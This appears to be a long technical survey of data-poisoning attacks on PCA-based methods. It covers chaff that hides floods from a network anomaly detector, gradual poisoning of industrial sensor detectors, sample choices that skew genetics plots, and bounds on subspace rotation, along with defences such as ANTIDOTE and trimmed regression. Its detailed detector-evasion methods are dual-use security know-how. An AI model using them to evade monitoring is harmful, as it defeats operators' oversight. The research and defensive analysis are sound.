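The researchers tested the attacks on traffic from 2004, when Abilene had 12 nodes and 144 flows, including those that enter and leave at the same node. Each week of data has 2,016 five-minute slots. The 54 variables cover traffic in both directions on the 15 links between nodes, and traffic entering and leaving the network at each node. The researchers trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next. They chose these two weeks because PCA missed the fewest attacks in them, which gave the detector a favourable starting point.

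For the test, they simulated a flood in each flow at each time slot, about 290,000 in all. Each flood set the flow's volume to 1.5 times the level that Lakhina's group had treated as anomalous. They then poisoned each flow separately and measured the share of floods that the detector missed.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of attacks. When chaff raised the mean traffic on the poisoned links by 10 per cent, the detector missed 28 per cent of the locally informed attacker's attacks and 38 per cent of the globally informed attacker's. The uninformed attacker was the least successful. With about 30 per cent more traffic, the globally informed attacker evaded detection over 90 per cent of the time, though an operator might well notice that much chaff.

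The first report, in 2008, used a slightly different version of Add-More-If-Bigger and found that the same 10 per cent of extra traffic raised the share of missed floods from 4 to 24 per cent. Only 4 per cent of extra traffic was enough to double the share. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that keeping more components did not protect the detector, because a larger normal subspace can more easily include the target flow's direction.

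Changing the alarm threshold does not solve the problem either. The researchers varied it over its whole range and compared the share of floods detected with the share of harmless slots that caused an alarm. With 20 per cent chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector did little better than one that raises alarms at random. A lower threshold would catch more floods, but it would also flag almost as large a share of the harmless slots.

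On clean data, nearly all flows had a typical residual rate above 1, so each byte of a flood could add at least one byte to the residual. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which were easy to attack without any preparation. An attacker who could not choose the route would have needed luck to get one of these two, but after poisoning could expect to succeed on many other routes.

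These percentages apply to simulated floods of a single size on one network in 2004. They would probably differ on a modern network, but the attack depends only on PCA's use of variance and the operator's need to retrain.

### Poisoning over several weeks

A sudden increase in traffic may attract attention, and a careful operator removes the slots that the current detector flags before training the next one. The attacker can avoid both problems by starting with a little chaff and sending more each week. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Each week's detector accepts most of the new chaff because it was trained on the previous week's, so the normal subspace turns a little further.

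The researchers tried increasing the average traffic on the attacked links by 1, 2, 5 or 15 per cent a week. After three weeks of growth at 5 per cent, the detector missed 50 per cent of floods, and at 15 per cent it missed more than 70 per cent. At 2 per cent, it also missed more than 50 per cent, but only after about ten weeks.

The filter removed only about 5 per cent of the chaff in the three slower schedules. In the fastest, it removed much more at first, but its rejection rate fell to the same level after a month because the detector had by then learned from too much poisoned traffic.

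An attacker who poisons a single week must add about 18 per cent more traffic to hide half of the floods. Growth of 5 per cent a week for three weeks adds up to nearly 16 per cent, so the slow attack does not save much chaff in total. Its advantage is that traffic changes little from one week to the next. An operator who compared the traffic with a clean week from a month earlier would see the whole increase, but might attribute it to ordinary growth.

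The evidence for the slow attack is weaker than for the single-week attack because it comes from simulated traffic. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much from week to week that PCA often performed poorly even without poisoning. They therefore fitted daily and weekly cycles to each flow and generated new weeks from them, adding random noise and occasional harmless anomalies. The simulated traffic had the same statistical properties every week, which is ideal for PCA. The attack succeeded even under these conditions, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on traffic that is already changing.

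### The ANTIDOTE defence

To resist these attacks, Rubinstein and colleagues built a detector called ANTIDOTE. It keeps the idea of a normal subspace but replaces the calculations that a few extreme values can distort. The most important change is to measure spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the variance. For values r₁, …, rₙ,

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|.

For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the MAD is 1 and the variance is 2. If the last value becomes 1,000, the MAD is still 1, while the variance rises to about 160,000. The MAD has a breakdown point of 50 per cent, the highest possible.

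A computer can find eigenvectors quickly, but there is no such shortcut for the direction with the largest MAD. ANTIDOTE therefore uses PCA-GRID, an algorithm that Croux and colleagues published in 2007, to search for it:

1. It centres the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records.
2. It takes a trial direction w and one of the original axes e, and tries a series of evenly spaced angles φ between −90 and 90 degrees. Each angle gives a new direction, cos φ·w + sin φ·e. The algorithm keeps the one along which the data have the largest MAD.
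3. It does the same with each of the other axes in turn, then goes through all the axes again with a narrower range of angles.
4. It removes the chosen direction from the data and starts again, until it has k directions.

ANTIDOTE also sets the alarm threshold differently. The Q-statistic assumes nearly normal residuals, but the real residuals included more large values than a normal distribution would. The Q-statistic threshold for PCA-GRID's residuals was so low that it would have flagged far too much harmless traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values. It does this using the median and the MAD of the squared residuals, so a few very large residuals in the training data have little effect on the threshold.

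ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as ordinary PCA on clean data, and better with as little as 5 per cent chaff. Against Add-More-If-Bigger, it missed about half as many floods as PCA at every level of chaff. With 10 per cent chaff it still missed roughly 14 per cent of floods, almost four times the rate for PCA on clean data. A high breakdown point limits how far an attacker can move the estimate, but it still allows smaller shifts. ANTIDOTE did better on most of the 144 flows, and where PCA was slightly ahead, both detectors worked very well.

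The attacks also ranked differently against ANTIDOTE. The globally informed attack, the strongest against PCA, was the weakest against ANTIDOTE because the researchers had designed it to increase variance. Random chaff worked about as well as it had against PCA. It shifts roughly half of the slots by the same amount, which splits the data into two groups of similar size and makes it hard for any method to identify the genuine one. The MAD also breaks down when about half of the values are corrupted. But random chaff had been fairly weak against PCA, and it still did much less damage than the two informed attacks had done to PCA.

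ANTIDOTE also resisted slow poisoning better than PCA. When the chaff grew by 1 or 2 per cent a week, the detector missed fewer than 20 per cent of floods after ten weeks. When it grew by 5 or 15 per cent, the attacker's success peaked after a few weeks and then fell. As the chaff grew, ANTIDOTE classified more of it as abnormal and removed it from the next week's training data, whereas PCA had become worse at this over time.

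The researchers did not design an attack specifically against ANTIDOTE, and they left the worst case open. The success of the crude random rule suggests that an attacker who knew about the MAD could do better than these results indicate. Later algorithms have proven limits on the damage from any attack that corrupts a given share of the records.

### Slow poisoning of neural detectors

Many newer anomaly detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm, as a large residual does in the PCA detector. Factories and utilities can use autoencoders to monitor their sensors, but must retrain the networks as equipment and conditions change. An attacker who controls a sensor could therefore start with slightly false readings and make them more false after each round of training.

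*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested this on data from a small water treatment plant built for research. In a typical attack, a sensor reports a low water level so that the controller keeps filling a tank until it overflows. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights and training schedule, but had to keep the poisoned readings from setting off an alarm.

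The researchers could not hide any of the ten attacks at full strength. They hid weaker versions of four, but three of these failed once the detector also monitored two related sensors, and the fourth failed with a lower alarm threshold. They concluded that autoencoders were resilient because physical processes link the sensor readings, so a false value for one sensor conflicts with the others.

A year later, the same two researchers and a third colleague reported a much less reassuring result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), using seven of the attacks on the same plant. Their simpler method moves the reported signal halfway towards the planned attack, takes a smaller step if this would cause an alarm, and retrains the detector after each accepted step. When the detector processed two consecutive readings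 at a time, this method hid all seven attacks. Six needed at most three poisoned samples, each containing a series of readings.

The attacks probably account for part of the difference. In 2020 the researchers used the recorded false readings, many of which were far outside the normal range. One water level was 1.8 times the highest value in the training data. In 2021 they recreated the attacks by making similar changes to normal data, and no change was larger than the sensor's normal range. Gradual training can make a detector accept a value more easily if that value has already appeared in its training data under other conditions.

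The 2021 study also found two useful defences. With sequences of 30 readings instead of two, one attack failed and the other six needed between 5 and 39 poisoned samples. Lowering the alarm threshold also blocked many attacks. Most of the tests used a threshold of 0.2, but Kravchik and colleagues found that it could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on this data. The first detectors had therefore allowed larger errors than necessary, which the attacker could exploit.

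How practical such attacks are depends on how much time the attacker has. In tests on artificial signals, the larger attacks often needed several times as many poisoned samples as the original training set contained. The researchers point out that over such a long period, ordinary changes in the plant could cancel the poison's effect, or a human operator could notice it.

Later research has examined other ways for bad data to enter. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that direct studies of poisoning these detectors are still much rarer than studies of evasion, and that the existing ones concentrate on detectors that keep retraining. It examines contamination of the data collected before a detector goes into service, when there is no earlier version of the detector to filter that data.

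Even a clean earlier model may not be enough to detect poisoning. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies a different kind of model, which predicts how an agent's surroundings will change. The defender compares each training record with a reference model's prediction and adds up the errors over time, so many small deviations can together trigger an alarm. This check caught aggressive poisoning but was less effective when the attacker also kept the poisoned records close to the reference model's predictions.

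## Changing the result by choosing the records: population genetics

Fake traffic hid a flood from the network detector by rotating the principal components. Genuine records can also rotate them if some groups supply many more records than others. This matters in population genetics, where researchers choose whom to sample and then often infer ancestry and history from a PCA plot.

### What geneticists read from the plots

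In genetic data, each record is a person and each variable is a marker, a position in the genome where the DNA comes in two versions. The value is the number of copies of one version that the person carries, which is 0, 1 or 2. A dataset may have hundreds of thousands of markers, so researchers usually plot only each person's position along the first two components.

Readers tend to assume that people who appear close together on a PCA plot have similar ancestry, and that a group between two others is a mixture of them. *Review of the Forensic Applicability of Biostatistical Methods for Inferring Ancestry* describes the typical plot, in which Sub-Saharan Africans, Europeans and East Asians form the corners of a triangle and mixed populations fall on the lines between their parent populations. Researchers also use principal components to place ancient remains among living populations and to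 correct studies of disease for differences in ancestry.

### A test with colours

*Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* (Elhaik, 2022) argues that researchers can steer PCA plots by choosing populations, sample sizes and markers. To test PCA on data with a known answer, Elhaik treated colours as populations. Each colour has three variables, the amounts of red, green and blue, so Red is (1, 0, 0), Green is (0, 1, 0), Blue is (0, 0, 1) and Black is (0, 0, 0). Individuals differ from their colour's values only by a little random noise. Black is at distance 1 from each of the other colours, which are √2 ≈ 1.41 from one another.

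With equal samples, the first two components explain 88 per cent of the variance. The plot shows an equilateral triangle with Black at its centre. PCA has dropped the direction of overall brightness, which shortens the distance between Black and each other colour from 1 to 0.82.

Elhaik then changed the sample sizes. With 10 Red, 200 Green, 50 Blue and 200 Black samples, Black appeared very close to Red. With 10 Red, 10 Green, 5 Blue and 200 Black, it appeared closest to Blue. He presents these results as a mock dispute between research groups, each finding a different origin for Black.

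In all five uneven samples in this dispute, Black appears closest to the colour with the fewest samples. A rare colour adds little variance, so PCA drops the direction that sets it apart. In the sample with 10 Red, the dropped direction is almost exactly the red axis, and the algebra gives a plotted distance between Red and Black of about 0.09, down from 1.

### Tests on human data

One of Elhaik's tests revisits a study of Indian populations by Reich and colleagues, who had used PCA alongside other methods. With 99 Europeans, 146 East Asians and 321 Indians, he reproduced their plot, in which Indians form a line of their own. He then added Africans and varied the numbers:

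| Africans | Europeans | East Asians | Indians | Where the Indians appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 100 | 321 | With Europeans |
| 477 | 253 | 23 | 321 | With East Asians |
| 25 | 220 | 490 | 320 | With Africans |
| 30 | 200 | 50 | 320 | Between Europeans and East Asians |

In the first three rows, the Indians appear with the smallest comparison group, as Black did with the rarest colour. The last row does not follow this pattern because real populations are not all equally distant from one another. A reader could not use the share of variance to decide which plot to trust. The first two components explained less than 8 per cent of the variance in the reproduced plot and between 8 and 14 per cent in most of the alternatives.

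When the samples are small, small changes in their sizes can change the result. With 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 Oceanians, the East Asians looked like a mixture of the other three groups. With 10 Europeans and 15 East Asians instead, the Europeans appeared on a line between Africans and East Asians.

A third group can also change how similar two others look. Elhaik plotted 135 Chinese, 133 Japanese and 115 Italians with 5, 25 or 50 Mexican Americans. He then clustered people by their positions on the plot and measured the share of Chinese and Japanese clusters that contained only one population. That share fell from 100 per cent with 5 Mexican Americans to 93 per cent with 25 and 40 per cent with 50. Higher components showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that the contrast between Chinese and Japanese had moved to a component outside the usual plot.

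The choice of markers also affected the result. In a plot of 105 British people, 115 Italians and 150 Iberians based on about 129,000 markers, the British did not overlap with the others. They overlapped considerably with about 30,000 markers from coding DNA, but much less with a similar number from introns, which are stretches inside genes that do not code for protein. The number of markers therefore cannot explain the whole difference. PCA was more robust to random markers in the colour data, where the main pattern survived until the random markers greatly outnumbered the real ones.

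### Why group sizes matter

*A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) had already explained why uneven samples distort the plots. Two people's copies of a piece of DNA descend from a single copy in a common ancestor. The time back to that ancestor is the coalescence time, and McVean showed that its average across the genome determines where people appear on the plot.

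He worked with covariances between people instead of between markers, which gives the same positions. The expected covariance between persons i and j is

(mᵢ + mⱼ − m − tᵢⱼ) / T,

where tᵢⱼ is their coalescence time, mᵢ is the average of person i's times with everyone in the sample, m is the average over all pairs, and T is the total length of the branches in the family tree. Two people have a high covariance if their common ancestor is recent compared with the ancestors they share with everyone else.

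Group sizes affect the result through the averages. If 80 people come from one population and 20 from another, the larger population supplies four fifths of the terms in every person's average. PCA also places the mean of the whole sample at zero, so the smaller group lies four times as far from the centre as the larger one.

McVean also considered nine populations on a square grid, where neighbours exchange migrants at equal rates. The first two components reproduced the grid when sample sizes were equal, but the grid appeared stretched and bent when they were unequal. Even an undistorted plot is compatible with more than one history, because migration between populations and a past split can produce the same coalescence times.

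### An example with three groups

Suppose three groups differ along two axes. Group A is at (−3, 0), B at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4), and we ignore differences within the groups. With 50 people in each, the variance is 6 along the horizontal axis and 3.56 along the vertical axis. The first component is therefore horizontal and separates A from B. C lies halfway between them on this component, so a reader might take it for a mixture of the two.

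Now suppose the researcher samples 200 people from C. The horizontal variance falls to 3 while the vertical variance stays at 3.56, so the first component becomes vertical. It separates C from A and B, which fall on the same point. A reader who looked only at this component might conclude that A and B were the same population.

If p is C's share of the sample, the two variances are 9(1 − p) and 16p(1 − p). The components swap when 16p exceeds 9, that is, when C makes up more than 56 per cent of the sample. With 50 people each in A and B, this takes 129 people from C. None of them needs an unusual value, unlike the points in the earlier injection example.

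A plot of both components would still show all three groups correctly. But four groups can differ along three axes, so a two-component plot may have to leave out a real difference, as happened with the four colours.

### Balancing the groups

McVean recommends reducing the larger samples until the groups are more equal, and calls this the only way to avoid the distortion. *Tracing the introduction of the invasive common myna using population genomics* checked its plots by subsampling and found that uneven samples had exaggerated the differences between well-sampled, inbred populations. *The Peruvian genome project* instead gave people from larger groups less weight in the PCA, which avoids discarding data. In the three-group example, weighting each person by one over the size of their group restores the variances of 6 and 3.56.

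Elhaik disputes that equal samples solve the problem, arguing that McVean's grid was unusually symmetrical. In one test, he left out a different one of 16 populations each time and took ten people from each of the other 15. Puerto Ricans appeared close to Europeans in one plot and between Africans and Europeans in another. With only ten people per population, some of this variation may come from the random choice of individuals, but the choice of populations also affects the components, even when samples are equal in size.

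Equal sampling also depends on how the populations are defined. If someone divides group C into four populations of 50, an analyst who takes 50 people from every population keeps all 200 people in C, and the components swap as before. Weighting by group size has the same weakness.

### Projecting new samples onto fixed components

Another common method is to compute the components from a reference set and then project new samples onto them. If an analyst computes them from 50 people in each of the three groups, adding more people from C later cannot change the components' directions.

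Projection can also measure mixed ancestry. McVean showed that someone with a quarter of their ancestry from A and three quarters from B lands, on average, three quarters of the way from A to B. He applied this to 20 African Americans, using Yoruba people from Nigeria and people of European ancestry from Utah as the reference groups. Most had between 70 and 90 per cent African ancestry.

This works only if the person is a mixture of the reference groups. McVean warns that a population can land between two others without being a mixture of them, as C does on the first component in the example. Elhaik produced a real case by projecting Japanese people onto components computed from Africans and Europeans, where they appeared to be a mixture of the two. The method stops the new samples' sizes from affecting the result, but a poorly chosen reference set still affects it.

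Projected samples also tend to land too close to the centre when there are many more markers than people. *Convergence and prediction of principal component scores in high-dimensional settings* (2012) tested an adjustment for this by leaving one person out of the PCA and predicting their position. Researchers now routinely use such corrections for ancient DNA, as in *Analysis of medieval burials from Ibiza reveals genetic and pathogenic diversity*.

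### Effects on studies of disease

Researchers looking for markers linked to a disease often include principal components in their models, so that a difference in ancestry between patients and healthy people does not look like an effect of a marker. Elhaik tested this correction on 300 Europeans and 20 Puerto Ricans with simulated disease markers. In all 12 analyses, correcting for two or ten components gave more false findings and fewer true ones than no correction. The test was small and covered only one mixture of populations, so it cannot show that the correction usually does harm.

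In a larger comparison, *Limitations of principal components in quantitative genetic association models for human studies* (Yao and Ochoa, 2023) found that a mixed model, which accounts for how closely each pair of people is related, usually performed best without any principal components.

A component may not represent ancestry. People tend to inherit neighbouring markers together, so a stretch of DNA can supply many near-copies of the same variable and dominate a component, as copied variables did in the earlier example. *Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies* notes that correcting for such a component may do little to remove the effects of ancestry and can bias the results. To avoid this, researchers usually thin out correlated markers before running PCA, as Elhaik did with his human data.

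### Which claims are disputed

Researchers agree that PCA is sensitive to sample sizes. McVean described this 13 years before Elhaik's paper, and *A cautionary note on the use of unsupervised machine learning algorithms*, a paper on malaria parasites, warns that uneven sampling can severely skew the results. Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity makes PCA useless, as Elhaik concludes, or means that they need to use it with care and check its results by other methods.

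Critics also question the colour model. *Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, by the GitHub user dshriner, reworks the model to separate calculating the components from dropping some of them. Keeping all three components preserves every distance between the colours exactly, so the distortion comes entirely from dropping one. A commenter on the forum The Motte objected that Black cannot be a mixture of Red, Green and Blue, because genetic mixing averages the parent populations and an equal mixture of the three colours would be dark grey (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The four colours are the corners of a pyramid, which each plot shows from a different angle.

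This objection weakens the mock dispute over Black's origin, but a reader of a real plot faces the same difficulty, because the plot doesn't show the dropped components. The objection also limits Elhaik's suggestion that a researcher could obtain almost any arrangement. In a plot drawn to the original scale, dropping components can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two groups that are far apart in the plot also differ in the full data, though with few markers the difference may be noise. Groups that overlap may still differ along a component that the plot leaves out.

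Elhaik's most widely reported claim is that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation. He used citations to estimate how many studies had used PCA, but did not test how many reached wrong conclusions. Many of these studies also used other methods. He recommends replacing PCA with an approach implemented in tools he helped develop, so he has a stake in the comparison.

In 2025 the journal eLife retracted a later paper by Nima Mohseni and Elhaik that criticised the use of PCA in physical anthropology. According to the notice, Behrens's *Retraction*, Elhaik could not verify the findings, and Mohseni disagreed with the retraction. The retracted paper used different data, so its retraction does not refute the 2022 genetic tests.

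### Evidence of manipulation

Elhaik deliberately chose sample sizes that gave contradictory plots, which shows that a researcher could do the same to support a favoured story. He accuses others of selecting convenient results and speculates about the motives of Reich and colleagues. But his evidence shows only that different choices would have given different plots, which would also be true if a team had run a single analysis in good faith. William Amos of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the study, is more cautious. He says in Lund University's *Study reveals flaws in popular genetic method* that a researcher who runs PCA several times will be tempted to choose the output with the best story.

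Samples can also be uneven without anyone aiming for a particular plot. *Typological thinking in human genomics research* describes how the creators of a widely used worldwide collection preferred isolated groups they thought were unmixed. That collection and another common one also include few African populations. The paper argues that these choices help produce the neat continental clusters in many plots. In a dataset from New York City, the clusters blur into a continuum.

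Filters that remove outlying or false records cannot detect this kind of selection, because every record is genuine. Anyone with the data can test a plot by balancing the groups or leaving one out. However, proving manipulation would require evidence of analyses that the researchers ran but did not publish.

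## The largest rotation a limited attacker can cause

Elhaik found misleading samples by trying different ones, and the best chaff for the network detector came from solving a simplified version of the real problem. For some simpler attacks on PCA, researchers have worked out exactly how far an attacker with a fixed budget can rotate the subspace.

### Adding one record

In *Adversarial Principal Component Analysis*, Pimentel-Alarcón, Biswas and Solís-Lemus (2017) ask where an attacker should place a single record of a given length to do the most damage. The genuine records lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace, and they measure the damage as the largest principal angle between this subspace and the one that PCA finds after the attack.

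Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues prove that the worst record has one part along the weakest component that PCA keeps and another part at right angles to the subspace. Together the two parts create covariance between these directions, which tilts the component. A record entirely inside the subspace does not turn it, and one entirely at right angles to it, like the points on the vertical axis in the earlier example, has no effect until it is long enough to displace a component.

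The result depends on the component's singular value, σ. Its square is the sum of the records' squared positions along the component, or the variance multiplied by the number of records. If the added record has length a, the worst angle θ between it and the weakest component satisfies cos 2θ = −a²/σ². The expression for the resulting rotation φ then simplifies to

sin 2φ = a²/σ².

If a² is half of σ², the worst record lies at 60 degrees to the component and turns it by 15 degrees. As a² approaches σ², the largest rotation approaches 45 degrees. Once a² exceeds σ², a record at right angles to the subspace replaces the component, and the largest rotation jumps to 90 degrees.

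The same algebra works for data that also vary outside the subspace if we replace σ² with the difference between the two sums of squares. This difference was 300 in the earlier example, so injected points with a total squared length of 150 can turn the first component by at most 15 degrees. The points on the diagonal turned it by 13.3 degrees, close to this limit.

The researchers also tested a program that updates its estimate of a four-dimensional subspace after each new record. About 5 per cent of the records were outliers of length 1, and σ was 5. The error rose sharply whenever a worst-case outlier arrived and fell gradually as genuine records came in, while random outliers made little difference. By the formula, one outlier can turn the current estimate by only 1.1 degrees, so a large error requires many outliers. The program rescaled its estimate after each update to give every new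 record the same influence. This helps the attacker, because in ordinary PCA σ grows as genuine records accumulate, so each outlier matters less.

A subspace can have a large principal angle and still be partly correct. A talk listed by the IEEE Signal Processing Society (IEEE SPS, 2021) measures the damage by chordal distance, which accounts for all the principal angles. It reports that one added record can change one angle completely but has very little effect on the second. An analyst who keeps four components could therefore lose one and still have the other three almost intact.

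### Altering the whole table

Li and colleagues consider a stronger attacker, who sees the whole data table X and can change any value in it. The attacker adds a table of changes, Δ, whose size ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The problem is to

maximise θ(X, X + Δ) subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ η,

where θ is the largest principal angle between the clean and altered subspaces and η is the attacker's budget.

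They begin with rank-one changes, which move all the records along the same line, although each record can move a different distance in either direction. Altering a single record is one example, and deleting a variable is another. The solution has three steps:

1. They rotate the axes to line up with the principal components. This changes neither the principal angles nor the size of Δ, and it reduces the clean table to a list of singular values.
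2. They show that the attacker should spend the whole budget on two directions, the weakest component that PCA keeps and the strongest that it drops. Only the singular values σₖ and σₖ₊₁ then matter.
3. Two choices remain: the line along which the records move, and how the movement is divided among the records. The researchers express each choice as an angle and find the best pair with calculus.

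The answer is easiest to picture when the data do not vary outside the subspace, so that σₖ₊₁ is zero. Imagine the weakest component as an arrow of length σₖ, whose tip the attacker can move by a distance of up to η. The possible new positions fill a circle around the old tip. The arrow turns furthest when it just touches the edge of this circle, which gives

sin θ = η/σₖ.

The best move therefore shortens the arrow slightly as well as pushing it sideways.

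Altering existing records can rotate the component much further than adding one record with the same budget. With a budget of σₖ/√2, alteration rotates it by 45 degrees and an added record by 15 degrees. With a budget of σₖ/10, the rotations are 5.7 and 0.3 degrees. For small budgets, the rotation from alteration is proportional to the budget, while the rotation from an added record is proportional to the square of the budget.

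When the dropped directions also vary, the result depends on the difference between the two singular values, D = σₖ − σₖ₊₁, and on their sum, S = σₖ + σₖ₊₁. A rank-one attack reaches 90 degrees when η is at least D. For smaller budgets, the solution simplifies to

sin²θ = [DS + η² − √((D² − η²)(S² − η²))] / (2DS).

Without the rank limit, different records can move along different lines. The attacker can then shrink the data along the kept component and stretch them along the dropped one, until the two singular values meet halfway. This takes a budget of only D/√2, or about 71 per cent of D. Below that threshold, the formulas of Li and colleagues combine into

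cos²2θ = (1 − 2η²/D²)(1 − 2η²/S²).

The rotation approaches 45 degrees as the budget nears the threshold and then jumps to 90.

### A worked example

The 100 records in the earlier example have sums of squares of 400 and 100 along the two axes, so the singular values are 20 and 10, D is 10 and S is 30. If the budget η is 5, the squared changes add up to 25 and a typical record moves by 0.5.

Without the rank limit, cos²2θ = (1 − 50/100)(1 − 50/900) = 0.472, which gives a rotation of 23.3 degrees. For a rank-one attack, sin²θ = (300 + 25 − √(75·875))/600 = 0.115, and the rotation is 19.8 degrees. The table compares these attacks with injected points placed in the worst direction. Its first column gives the total squared change for alterations and the total squared length for injected points.

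| Total | Rank-one alteration | Any alteration | Injected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8° | 4.3° | 0.1° |
| 25 | 19.8° | 23.3° | 2.4° |
| 50 | 29.3° | 90° | 4.8° |
| 100 | 90° | 90° | 9.7° |
| 300 | 90° | 90° | 90° |

At the first 90-degree entry in each column, the two components tie, and the slightest further change makes them swap.

The attacker reaches the tie with a total of 50 by multiplying every horizontal value by 0.75 and every vertical value by 1.5, which makes both standard deviations 1.5. A typical record moves by only 0.71, and the elongated cloud of points becomes round without any outliers being created.

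Collecting more data does not protect against this attack. The total budget the attacker needs grows with the number of records, but the typical movement per record stays the same. That movement equals the difference between the standard deviations along the two components, divided by √2.

### Damage to predictions

Li and colleagues tested their calculated attacks on random tables with five records and five variables, keeping three components. For each budget, they also tried 100,000 random attacks of each type, all of which rotated the subspace less than the calculated attack did. When the clean data lay entirely within three dimensions, both calculated attacks also rotated the subspace much more than adding one record did.

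They then measured the effect on principal component regression, which predicts an outcome from the records' positions along the first k components. The data were 60 samples of gasoline, with the light intensity at 401 wavelengths as the variables and the octane rating as the outcome. They trained the regression on 80 per cent of the samples, using four components, and tested it on the rest.

Li and colleagues scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome. In both training and testing, R² fell as the budget increased. The attack without a rank limit did more damage and caused a sudden drop in R² when the budget reached 71 per cent of σ₄ − σ₅. The test set contained only 12 samples, but the drop came at the budget where, in theory, the rotation jumps to 90 degrees.

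The two-variable example shows why predictions can fail so suddenly. Suppose the outcome equals the horizontal value, and the analyst keeps one component and gives it the best possible weight. After a rotation of θ, R² on clean records is

4cos²θ / (4cos²θ + sin²θ).

It is 0.96 after a rotation of 23.3 degrees and 0.8 at 45 degrees, but falls to zero at 90 degrees. An attacker just below the threshold therefore does modest damage, but slightly exceeding it makes the model useless. If the outcome depended on the vertical value instead, the same attack would improve the predictions.

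### When regression resists an added record

Principal component regression can also protect against poisoning. *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (Huang, Hogg and Villar, 2020) compares it with ordinary least squares, which uses all the variables. The attacker adds one record and chooses its features and outcome, within a size limit ε.

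Ordinary least squares can fail completely when there are more variables than records. The existing records then don't vary in some directions, and the attacker adds a record that lies a tiny distance δ along one of them. To fit that record's outcome, the regression gives the direction a weight of about the record's remaining prediction error divided by δ. If the remaining error is 1 and δ is 0.01, the weight is 100. Future records do vary in that direction, so the attacker can make the prediction errors for them as large as they like by reducing δ.

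Principal component regression drops this direction because it has almost no variance. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust when the kth largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the smallest one it keeps, is much larger than the attack. These eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of X. The method divides by a component's eigenvalue to get the weight along it, so if all the kept eigenvalues are large, one small record cannot change the weights much.

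The experiment used 64 training records and different numbers of variables, with the largest 32 eigenvalues of the full covariance matrix multiplied by 100. Adding one record of size 1 caused very large errors in ordinary least squares once there were more variables than records. It had little effect on ridge regression or on a regression that kept 32 principal components.

The theoretical argument has some gaps. The proof for principal component regression is only a sketch. A related proof, for ordinary least squares with fewer variables than records, assumes that an added record can push the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX towards zero. This is impossible, because an added record can only increase the sums of squares. Two components can also swap even when the kept eigenvalue is large, if the next eigenvalue is nearly as large. The conclusion is more convincing in the setting Huang and colleagues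 have in mind, where the kept eigenvalues are large and the dropped ones are small.

They also acknowledge that they designed their attack for ordinary least squares. An attack on principal component regression would try to make the regression keep a different component. They argue that this would be easy to detect, because the poisoned record would have to lie outside the usual subspace and be longer for larger datasets. In the two-variable example, a single record must be more than √(3n) from the mean to swap the components, a distance of about 17 for 100 records and 173 for 10,000.

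But this argument applies only to a single record. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the records can keep them at a fixed distance, and one who alters the whole table needs no outliers.

### Recovering the subspace from poisoned data

Liu, Li and colleagues (2016) propose a regression method for datasets with many poisoned records in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. They assume that n genuine records lie in a k-dimensional subspace, apart from some noise, and that an attacker who knows the algorithm adds n₁ records with any features and outcomes.

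Without noise, they can say exactly when a defender can recover the subspace. Let M be the largest number of genuine records that fit into a subspace of only k − 1 dimensions. Recovery is possible if and only if

n₁ + M < n.

The number of poisoned records that a defender can tolerate depends on how widely the genuine ones are spread. Suppose 100 genuine records lie in a plane, and 70 of them lie on one line through the origin. An attacker can choose a different plane through this line and add 30 records in it. Both planes then contain 100 records, and the defender cannot tell which is genuine. If the attacker adds only 29, only the genuine plane contains 100. If no two genuine records lie on the same line through the origin, M is 1 and the defender can tolerate 98 poisoned records, almost half of the combined dataset.

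With noise, the condition for exact recovery is that the true subspace fits all the noisy genuine records with less error than any wrong subspace fits any n − n₁ of them. This is very demanding, because a slightly tilted subspace counts as wrong but fits almost as well as the true one, and it has to fit fewer records. With ordinary random noise, a defender can realistically hope only for approximate recovery.

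Even if the defender finds the right subspace, the attacker can place records inside it and give them false outcomes. Liu and colleagues therefore use a trimmed regression that ignores the n₁ records with the largest prediction errors. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they fit the model, keep the n records with the smallest errors, and refit until the selection stops changing. They find the subspace in a similar way. The procedure always converges, but not necessarily to the best answer.

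They also prove a limit on the extra prediction error. It is proportional to the variance of the noise in the outcomes and to

(1 + √(1/(1 − γ)))²,

where γ is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of genuine ones. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases this factor by 38 per cent, and raising it to 0.9 makes it about four times as large.

In tests on 400 artificial records with 400 variables, the method identified every poisoned record, even when there were 150. An earlier method, outlier pursuit, became much less accurate once there were 20 poisoned records. The new method's predictions were nearly as good as those of a linear regression trained without any poisoned records.

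For this to work, the defender must know enough to assume at least the true number of dimensions and to keep no more records than there are genuine ones. In the tests, half of the poisoned subspace came from the genuine one and the rest was random. The poisoned features were therefore not tailored to the trimming, and the attack was not the strongest possible. The same four researchers published *Robust linear regression against training data poisoning* in 2017.

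### The attacker's knowledge and later work

Most of these results assume a very well-informed attacker. To construct the worst single record, the attacker must know the true subspace and its weakest component, and Li and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the whole table. The weak results of their random attacks show how much an attack's strength depends on this knowledge.

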